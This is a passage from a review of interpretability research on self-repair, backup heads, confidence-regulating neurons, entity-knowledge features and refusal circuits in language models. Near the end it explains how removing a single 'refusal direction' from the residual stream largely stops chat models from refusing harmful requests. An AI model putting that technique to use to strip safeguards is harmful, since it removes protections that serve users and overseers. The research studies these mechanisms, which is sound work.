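For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. The researchers replace that output with the head's output on unrelated text, which reduces its direct effect to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

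Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on the 2 percent of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. It ranged from close to zero to more than the head's original effect, in which case the model did better without the head.

Part of it comes from normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. A head that supports the right answer often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head with nothing but normalization after it

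change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.50. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's effect, even though no later component responded.

Rushing and Nanda observed the effect of normalization in isolation in Pythia-160M, where the last layer's heads and MLP work in parallel, so only normalization comes after them. The residual stream shrank on 91 percent of the selected tokens when they replaced one head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Across many layers and several models, normalization offset roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough indication because the ratio is unstable when the direct effect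 is small.

The other cause is what they call anti-erasure. For example, an early head might add x to a token's logit, and a later neuron might respond by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron's subtraction disappears too, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The 0.7x difference between this drop and the head's direct contribution counts as self-repair.

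Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They ablated a head just before that layer and identified the neuron that compensated most for the ablation on each token. It usually lowered the correct token's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons can account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active one offset at least 10 percent of a head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. But the neurons responsible differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

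The paper also casts doubt on the idea that backup name movers are held in reserve. On more general text, these heads sometimes copy names even when nothing is ablated. They also start copying names on the original task if researchers give them the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same cue in the stream, which signals that a name needs copying. The earlier heads usually act on it first and may write a signal that the task is done. If so, a later head only has to read whether the cue is still there and does not need to detect a failure.

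Self-repair does not seem to occur for all heads. Rushing and Nanda noticed none for induction heads or for heads that attend to the previous token. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and that much of it may be a side effect of putting a model into states it does not normally reach.

### Conditional co-ablation

If backups do exist, ordinary methods may fail to find them. In July 2026, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proposed a search designed for this purpose. The researcher first chooses a primary set S, the components already known to do the job. For every other component u, the method compares two effects:

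δ(u) = logits with everything present − logits with u removed

δ(u | S) = logits with S removed − logits with both S and u removed

The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

score(u) = size of δ(u | S) − size of δ(u)

The method measures the size of a change in the logits by taking its variance across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and averaging over prompts. A change that adds the same number to every logit has size zero and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

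These are the same four runs as in the pairwise interaction test, except that a whole set replaces component A. The score compares only sizes, so it doesn't show whether u helps or harms the correct answer.

Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on the intact model can miss a backup completely. Their example uses a switch q, which is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent. A backup has activity b, normally 1, and the answer gets a push of size w:

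output = base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

With the primary set present, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing the backup or nudging it slightly therefore changes nothing, just as it would for a component with no connection to the output. Any score based on examining each component separately in the intact model will be the same for both, even though the whole push depends on b once the primary set is gone.

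The researchers tested the method on the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then ranked the other 141 heads in different ways and scored each ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
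| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

To check whether the result simply reflected damage to the model, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40. When the researchers held normalization's divisors at their original values, the AUC rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, so normalization doesn't explain the result either.

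Researchers originally identified the backups by removing the name movers, which creates a risk of circularity. The team therefore built another list of five weakly active name-copying heads, using only their behavior in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation recovered these heads with an AUC of 0.983.

Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups. The intact model is also more informative than the comparison with 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked the name movers' activity reached an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name reached 0.96. The proof does not cover these rankings, because they use relationships between heads or knowledge of the task. The backups are also not completely dormant in practice.

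To check whether the backups' response matters, the team removed the name movers while freezing the eight backups at their original outputs, so the backups could not respond. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's own top eight heads instead lowered the lead by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely. So the heads that the method finds help to maintain the answer.

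But a high score doesn't show that a head responds to the loss. Two of the documented backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as two of the name movers and an earlier layer than the third, so removing the name movers cannot change what these heads write. If ablating these heads has a larger effect once the name movers are gone, later components must be the cause. For example, L10H7 might now suppress the name less.

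The direct contributions of the heads to the correct name's lead suggest that such changes are large:

| Heads | All present | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The documented backups contribute 1.11 more than before and the other heads contribute 1.17 more, so about half of the compensation from attention heads comes from outside the documented backups. These other heads include L10H7, and their combined contribution had counted against the correct name.

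Evidence from beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a separate measure of repair in 12 tests covering four kinds of head. The correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads their method chose to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also worked better than adding the model's next strongest induction heads, which is a harder comparison.

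The method may be most useful to overseers when removing a component doesn't stop an unwanted behavior. They could then search for components that became important after the removal and examine those next.

### The dose law

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu published the rival account in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components that seem to compensate for a removed component were already coupled to it. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it cannot show whether a later component switched on after the removal or had been responding in proportion all along. To distinguish these possibilities, they varied the strength of the signal in steps.

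Their main experiments asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. The design has four steps:

1. Pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts, and keep the pairs that the model judges correctly.
2. Find the "core", the one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. In each model, giving the core its value from the opposite statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict.
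3. Set the core to a chosen dose, λ. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from the paired statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them.
4. At each dose, replace a later component's activation with the one it has on the paired statement, where the core is equally far from the midpoint on the other side. The component's contribution E is the resulting drop in the correct verdict's lead.

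In symbols, if a is the core's normal activation and a′ its activation on the paired statement, step 3 sets the core to

(a + a′)/2 − λ(a′ − a)/2

The proposed law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is the strength of the coupling. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a relay if γ is positive, meaning that it supports the verdict more as the core's signal grows, and a counterweight if γ is negative.

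One neuron in Gemma shows how a counterweight can look like self-repair. For true statements, its fitted values are own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73, so it lowers the correct verdict's lead by about 1.06 logits in the intact model but by only 0.33 when the core is neutralized (λ = 0). A researcher comparing the two states would record a gain of 0.73 from this neuron, even though it lowers the lead in both.

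The team chose candidates using only the weights, picking neurons and other directions that raise or lower the scores of words about truth. Of the 81 candidates that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. This test shows that these 68 respond to the core, but not necessarily in a straight line, since a curve with a clear overall slope would also pass.

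The held-out doses, λ = ½ and −½, are a better test of the shape. The researchers fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, with separate "own" values for true and false statements, then used it to predict the results at the held-out doses. The typical error was 9 percent of the component's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model.

These doses lie between the fitted ones, however, so any smooth curve should predict the responses fairly well. Joining the neighboring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits. The law is a useful approximation between the two natural activations, but it is not exact.

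The weights offer some independent evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. In each model, the researchers measured how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions each component reads. Components with a closer match tended to have stronger couplings, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match doesn't predict the sign or exact size of γ. It also correlates about equally well with the component's ordinary effect on the verdict, so it may not measure the coupling specifically.

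### Why ablations might give noisy results

If the law holds, every ablation that sets the core to some fixed value v is equivalent to a dose:

λ = 2 × (midpoint − v) ÷ (a′ − a)

The researcher chooses v, but the dose also depends on the two activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. Replacing the core with its average gives a dose near zero overall, but the dose can be extreme when the two activations are close together, and Ahmad and colleagues found values as far as 5.1 from zero. Substituting an activation from a random prompt controls the dose no better, because a prompt with the same answer leaves the core almost unchanged, while one with the opposite answer nearly reverses it.

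This could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found. But their experiments used general text, where prompts have no natural opposites, and Ahmad and colleagues have not tested the law on such text.

The two papers also disagree about how much normalization contributes to compensation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they audited to it, while Rushing and Nanda's rough figure is 30 percent. But the interventions differ, and swapping a neuron's value between true and false statements may not shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

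Entire layers also counteract one another in unmodified models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tends to point partly in the opposite direction from that of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. In the OLMo models, this pattern was absent early in training and developed later.

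The researchers then multiplied one layer's contribution by amounts between 0 and 2 before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. When they multiplied the contribution by 0, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, as a backup's would. This effect was strongest in early layers. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme settings never occur in normal use and that the backup-like effect may have a different cause.

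These results support the idea that one component constantly opposes another, and does so less when the other weakens. But they can't explain the backup name movers, which were found in GPT-2, one of the two model families where Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern.

### The same circuit under both accounts

Ahmad and colleagues tested the dose law on GPT-2 small's name task. Their core was the pair of name movers in layer 9, and they varied its signal between two versions of a sentence with the names swapped. Ten heads from the published work on the task are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of them responded roughly linearly, with a reliable slope, and all seven slopes were negative. The steepest was −0.89, for L10H7, and the next was −0.13, for a backup name mover.

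Of the other three, heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. Head 11.10, the second negative name mover, had a curved response, apparently because the core's signal reaches it largely through L10H7. When the researchers added L10H7 to the core, so that its signal followed the same doses, head 11.10's response became nearly straight.

The count of seven is somewhat fragile. With a different reference, all ten heads passed. When the team left out the measurement at the normal dose, two reachable heads no longer passed, and a head in layer 8 that the core cannot influence passed.

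A head with a negative slope can also still favor the correct answer. The eight documented backups together add 0.57 to the correct name's lead in the intact model. A head that always helps, but helps more when the name movers' signal is weaker, has a negative γ and counts as a counterweight under the dose law, though most people would call it a backup. On this circuit, the two accounts therefore differ mainly over whether the coupling is active before anything fails.

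The two groups disagree most directly about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as an example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of only −0.012, within two standard errors of zero. They altered only two of the name movers, but the third is in the same layer as head 10.6 and cannot affect it.

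The type of intervention may explain the difference. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers copy, but they still copy one. If head 10.6 responds to whether any name has been copied, as Rushing and Nanda's idea of a shared cue would suggest, it would respond to a deletion but not an exchange. The two teams also used different measures, as one recorded the head's direct effect and the other its total effect.

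### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A hypothetical case, which comes from neither paper, shows why the usual experiments cannot settle the matter. Suppose a head has own = +0.5 and γ = −0.5. At the normal dose, λ = 1, its contribution is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. At λ = 0 the coupling term vanishes and the contribution is +0.5. A researcher who compares only these two states would see what looks like a dormant backup becoming active, and conditional co-ablation would give the head a high score. But own and γ are the same in both states. The head contributes nothing in the intact model only because its independent support and its coupling to the core happen to cancel.

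Now compare it with a head that really is inactive until most of the signal is gone, and switches on at λ = 0.25:

| Dose λ | Standing counterweight | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The accounts make different predictions close to the normal state. The counterweight should begin to help immediately if researchers weaken the name movers' signal slightly, and begin to do harm if they strengthen it slightly. The dormant backup should do neither. To test this, researchers would need to make small changes in both directions on the same text, separately for each head. They should use both deletion and exchange, because head 10.6 may respond to only one of them. They should also repeat the test with L10H7 held fixed, since it can pass the core's influence on to heads in layer 11.

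Neither team ran this full experiment, but Gong and colleagues did part of it. They scaled down the name movers' output in quarters and measured how much the correct name's lead depended on each documented backup:

| Share of name movers' output removed | Average effect of ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

They describe this as a graded handover from the name movers to the backups. The dose law also predicts it almost exactly. With λ as the fraction of output remaining, a line with own = 0.104 and γ = −0.057 passes within 0.001 of every point. This λ differs slightly from that of Ahmad and colleagues, who measured the signal between two prompts. The effect starts to rise when the first quarter of the output is removed, with no sign of a threshold.

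This favors an always-active coupling for the backups as a group. However, the figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and the average could also look like a straight line if individual heads switched on at different points on different prompts.

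## 2024 to 2025: components that regulate confidence and hold back a default answer

L10H7 and the counterweights each oppose a particular signal, such as the score of one name. In 2024 and 2025, researchers described components with broader effects. Some neurons make a model more or less confident in whatever it is predicting, and some features help determine whether it answers a factual question or says that it doesn't know. These components might track how reliable the model's predictions are, or they might just respond to patterns in the text, such as a repeated phrase or an unfamiliar name.

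### Entropy neurons

The last layer of GPT-2 small contains a few neurons with very large output weights but almost no direct effect on the score of any particular token. Training penalizes large weights, so these should have shrunk if the neurons were useless. Earlier researchers had called them entropy neurons because raising their activity changed the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these neurons change the entropy.

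GPT-2 small's unembedding gives almost no weight to about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream, so a vector in those directions barely changes the logits directly. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions, but a large output from them still increases the final normalization's divisor, which shrinks every logit.

For an invented example, suppose the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 10, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length is now √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. Normalization divides by twice as much as before, and all the logits halve:

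| Next token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | 6 | 86.7% | 3 | 66.5% |
| love | 4 | 11.7% | 2 | 24.5% |
| peace | 2 | 1.6% | 1 | 9.0% |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident in the first one.

An entropy neuron is a controller because it changes how much the other components' signals affect the output. In the example, "war" loses 1 logit of its lead over "love" and 2 of its lead over "peace", so the loss depends on how large a lead the rest of the model gave "war" over each word. The neuron isn't a gate, because it weakens all signals by the same proportion.

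To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the ablation with the normalization divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. From the two results they calculated

share due to normalization = 1 − (direct effect ÷ total effect)

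The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small part of the total. Normalization accounted for about 80 percent of the effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout may be one reason for the difference, because a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had more pronounced unused directions than one trained without it.

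*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examined GPT-2 models with normalization removed, which should disable their entropy neurons. These models were overconfident, as expected, but disabling the neurons did not fully explain this. When the researchers ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium for comparison, the entropies matched, but prediction error still differed by 2 percent.

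### What entropy neurons respond to

Stolfo and colleagues studied one GPT-2 small neuron, 11.2378, in most detail. It works as a hedge, slightly increasing the model's error when a confident prediction is right and reducing the error when the prediction is wrong. In one web text, for example, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the error.

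This could mean that the neuron detects likely mistakes. To find out what drives it, the researchers used text in which a passage of 100 tokens appears twice. During the second copy, induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict the token that followed it, so the model becomes very confident. Neuron 11.2378 also becomes more active. When the researchers prevented its activity from rising above its average from the first copy, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70 percent. On naturally occurring repetitions, it fell by up to 20 percent.

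The researchers then changed the induction heads while keeping the text the same. Induction heads tend to attend to the first token when they have nothing to copy, so the researchers forced the strongest one to attend there. The neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4, while disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect. The neuron therefore qualifies as a monitor, because it responds to the induction head's activity and not just to the repeated text.

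Next, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition. This removes the information about which token to copy but keeps what is common to all repetitions. The activation fell only to about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that copying is under way. But adding the same average output during the first copy had little effect, so the signal alone is not enough to activate the neuron. The signal probably also reaches the neuron indirectly, through a head in the last layer and several late MLPs.

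The neuron lowers confidence whenever the model is copying, which helps on average if copying tends to make the model overconfident. These results don't suggest that the neuron can distinguish good copies from bad ones.

### Token-frequency neurons

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token according to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move the output toward or away from this frequency distribution, and called them token-frequency neurons.

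"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" (2024) uses ablation to find neurons that raise or lower tokens' logits according to how frequent the tokens are. The test uses a vector containing the logarithm of each token's frequency, minus the average. After ablating a neuron, it restores the part of the logits that lies along this vector. If this removes much of the ablation's effect, the neuron works largely through token frequency. For the clearest such neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B, this route accounted for about 60 percent of the effect.

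One neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the output toward the token frequency distribution because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. Several token-frequency neurons became more active during repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues did not test whether these neurons respond to the induction heads, so the neurons might only be responding to the text.

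### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can be confident about a question it knows nothing about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model knows anything about a person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

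For each sparse-autoencoder feature, they calculated

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

The same score with the signs reversed identifies features for unknown entities. The features chosen as most general were those whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. The highest-scoring ones were in the middle layers. One feature in the 2-billion-parameter model responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

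The researchers then asked the chat version of this model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already refused to answer. When they added the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual stream, the model refused almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and the model invented facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a question about a famous player made the model refuse. When they edited the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, the model refused much less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

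The unknown-entity feature therefore acts as a gate that blocks an answer when active, partly by reducing attention to the entity's name. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 help carry facts from the name to the position where the answer begins, and they attend to the name more when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name reduced this attention even for known entities, while adding the known-entity direction increased it. The unknown-entity feature can therefore make a fact harder to retrieve and a refusal more likely.

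However, the steering vector was about twice as long as the residual stream, so the steering experiments show what the direction can do when added at that strength but are weaker evidence of its normal role. The weight edit is better evidence of that role because it removes the direction instead of exaggerating it.

Ferrando and Obeso's team sorted entities by what the model could recall rather than by how famous they were, so the features track something about the model's knowledge. But every comparison between known and unknown entities also changed the name, so a feature that tracked only how often a name appeared in training might also separate the two groups. The features also come before the heads that retrieve the facts, so they can at best predict whether retrieval will succeed, not respond to the result. To show that they monitor the model's knowledge, researchers would have to change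 what a model can recall about a name without changing the name.

The team also found a feature, active just before the answer, that helped distinguish questions the chat model would get right from those it would get wrong (AUC 0.73). The feature also responds to ordinary text about unknown or undisclosed things, such as the cause of a fire. Its link to accuracy is a correlation and does not show that the model uses the feature to avoid or correct errors.

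### The default "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They tested the model with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Given an unfinished sentence about which sport he plays, with no chat formatting, the model completed it with "Pickleball". When the question was put to it in a chat, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

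In this account, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which promote the apology and block an answer. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, which allows the model to reply "Basketball".

This explains one kind of made-up answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, although it could not correctly name one of his papers. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, those features were inactive, and the model answered that it could not name a paper.

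### How an attribution graph shows inhibition

The researchers found this circuit with attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP layers using features that are each active on only a small share of text. Putting these features in place of the MLPs gives a "replacement model". For a single prompt, the graph shows the active features as nodes and their direct influences on one another as edges:

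edge = activity of the source feature × weight from source to target

Each feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. A negative edge means that the source inhibits the target. With invented numbers, the edges into a "can't answer" feature might look like this:

| Source | Question about Batkin | Question about Jordan |
|---|---|---|
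| Chat-format features | +4 | +4 |
| Unfamiliar-name features | +3 | 0 |
| Known-answer features | 0 | −6 |
| Total | +7 | −2 |

If the threshold is 1, the feature is active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan. A graph normally shows only active features, so a completely inhibited feature disappears from it. The team got around this by comparing the two prompts and adding features that were active on only one of them. This works only if researchers already suspect what the model might be suppressing.

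The replacement model also leaves out two of the control routes described above. It takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can't show one feature redirecting a head's attention, as the entity features in Gemma do. It also fixes the normalization divisors, so a graph wouldn't show an entropy neuron's main effect. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which influence other features but are unexplained. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes.

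### Which connections held up

Because a graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested its predictions by changing features in Haiku itself:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate known-answer features | Names an apparently random sport |
| Michael Jordan | Inhibit known-answer features | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Underspecified" |
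| Michael Jordan | Activate unfamiliar-name features | No refusal |
| Josh Batson | Activate known-answer features | Invents a paper |
| Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually refuses |

The inhibitory connection from known-answer features to "can't answer" features has the best support, because changes in both directions affected the model's replies as the graph predicted. The link from unfamiliar names to refusal has weaker support, because activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan. The known-answer features may have kept the "can't answer" features off, but the graph might also be incomplete. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

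The team also measured how the "can't answer" features responded. These measurements can be weaker evidence than the model's replies, because the intervention method holds earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees that some of the feature changes agree with the graph.

Activating known-answer features for Batson without changing the text reduced the activity of the "can't answer" features and made the model invent a paper. If that response is not an artifact of the method, the "can't answer" features monitor the known-answer features. But this doesn't show that the circuit checks whether the model has the answer. In the Karpathy case, it responded to a familiar name even though the model didn't have the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say the model may simply be making "a plausible guess of what it is likely to know".

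They also often saw features in late layers that are active just before a certain word and lower that word's score. One such feature lowers the score of "Austin" when the model is about to say it. They suspect that these features regulate confidence, as L10H7 may do, but are unsure of the features' exact role.

### Later tests in other models

The transcoder used to build an attribution graph might create structure that the original model lacks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided the transcoder by tracing individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They repeated another of the Haiku case studies, in which the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups as the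 features in Haiku, and changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer.

This makes it less likely that such circuits are artifacts of transcoders. But the Dallas circuit contains no default refusal, so it supports the "can't answer" circuit only indirectly. Neuron tracing has no error nodes, but it still holds attention patterns and normalization fixed.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested more directly whether signals before a refusal come from the model's internal state or from obvious features of the question. Kazei trained probes on three small models to predict whether they would refuse or give a wrong answer, and compared the probes with classifiers that saw only features such as the question's words, length and topic. The probes beat the classifiers by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 on Gemma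 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was no larger than noise for Kazei's own questions, but it was 18 to 25 points on two standard question sets.

So the models' activations contain information about upcoming refusals that simple features of the question do not. This doesn't establish monitoring, because a model computes its activations from the question, and a probe might pick up a subtler property of the text. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. Kazei concludes that a question's apparent recency, not uncertainty about the particular fact, triggers refusal in Qwen.

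Kazei also found that a reply that opens like a refusal may still go on to give an answer. Pushing Qwen's activations in any of three directions made it start most of its wrong answers with a typical refusal opening, often the word "As". Only about a third of these replies became real refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced real refusals at the same rate. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but didn't change correct answers. The directions therefore seem to control how a reply opens and have little to do with whether the model knows the fact.

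Ferrando and Obeso's team counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, and Lindsey and colleagues traced the Batkin refusal from the first word of the apology. Kazei found that in Gemma 2 2B, 87 percent of refusal openings became full refusals after a push larger than the residual stream, but only 30 to 40 percent did after a smaller push. The strength of the push may therefore explain some of the near-total refusal in the 2024 experiments.

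The default may differ between models. Kazei found no distinct feature for made-up answers in Qwen, and suggests that they come from the model's ordinary attempt to answer when the fact is missing. That would make answering the default in Qwen, whereas in Haiku's chats the default is to decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked many models about people of varying fame and found a similar split in behavior. Some models often declined to describe obscure people, while others always produced a confident biography.

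*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that models that had learned to say "I don't know" about unknown people did so much less often when their data contained strong spurious correlations. These are superficial patterns that make a particular answer seem likely. The result resembles the Karpathy error, in which a plausible association took the place of knowledge, but the behavior alone doesn't show that the same kind of circuit is responsible.

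Training may also affect how much a model's activations reveal about what it knows. Kazei used probes to predict whether a model's answers would be correct. On Kazei's own questions, the probes for Qwen beat the question-only classifiers by at most about 3 points. On balanced samples of the two standard question sets, the probes' advantage for Llama was 21 to 25 points, which was several times their advantage for Qwen on one set and about twice as large on the other. Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it had previously answered confidently but wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. This step could explain the difference, but testing that would require training the same model with and without it.

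## 2024 to 2025: the refusal direction and the separate recognition of harm

Chat models decline some questions because they lack the answer, and developers also train them to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, researchers found that they could switch this refusal on or off in many models by changing one direction in the residual stream. A year later, another team reported that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they are about to refuse it. If a model can recognize that a request is harmful and still comply, there may be a control step between recognizing harm and responding.

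### Estimating and testing the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests and recorded the residual stream just after the request, at the template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. For a given layer and token position, the candidate direction is

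r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

This calculation, called difference in means, gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position. The researchers chose among the candidates by intervening on each one and checking whether refusal changed.

To test necessity, the researchers removed the residual stream's component along r while the model read harmful requests, and the models largely stopped refusing. To test sufficiency, they added r while the model read harmless requests, and the models refused things they would normally answer. The refusal direction is therefore a controller, and it acts as a gate that blocks an answer when active. However, the second test doesn't show that r is sufficient by itself, because the rest of the model was running normally and r's effect may depend on other signals.

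Removing the refusal direction had little effect on most standard benchmarks. The main exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that removal lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 8 percentage points in seven models. Weakening refusal can also change how often models report that someone has altered their activations, so the direction may affect more than refusal.

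Removing the refusal direction does not always eliminate refusal. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that removing it cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent.

### Why a direction is not a module

These tests show where researchers can change the decision, but not which components write the direction, which ones read it, or what information the writing components use. Any head or MLP can write along r, and a difference between two averages can combine several signals. Because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused, the direction could represent the harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of both.

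*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) searched for the attention and MLP blocks that write the refusal direction. In each of four models, it found a small set of blocks that together could reproduce the effect of steering.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced which later components respond when researchers add or subtract a refusal vector. They treated each link from one component's output to a later component's input as a separate connection, and held all but a chosen set at their unsteered values. In three models, 8 to 11 percent of the connections were enough to recover 85 percent of the vector's effect on the tokens where the steered and unsteered replies differed.

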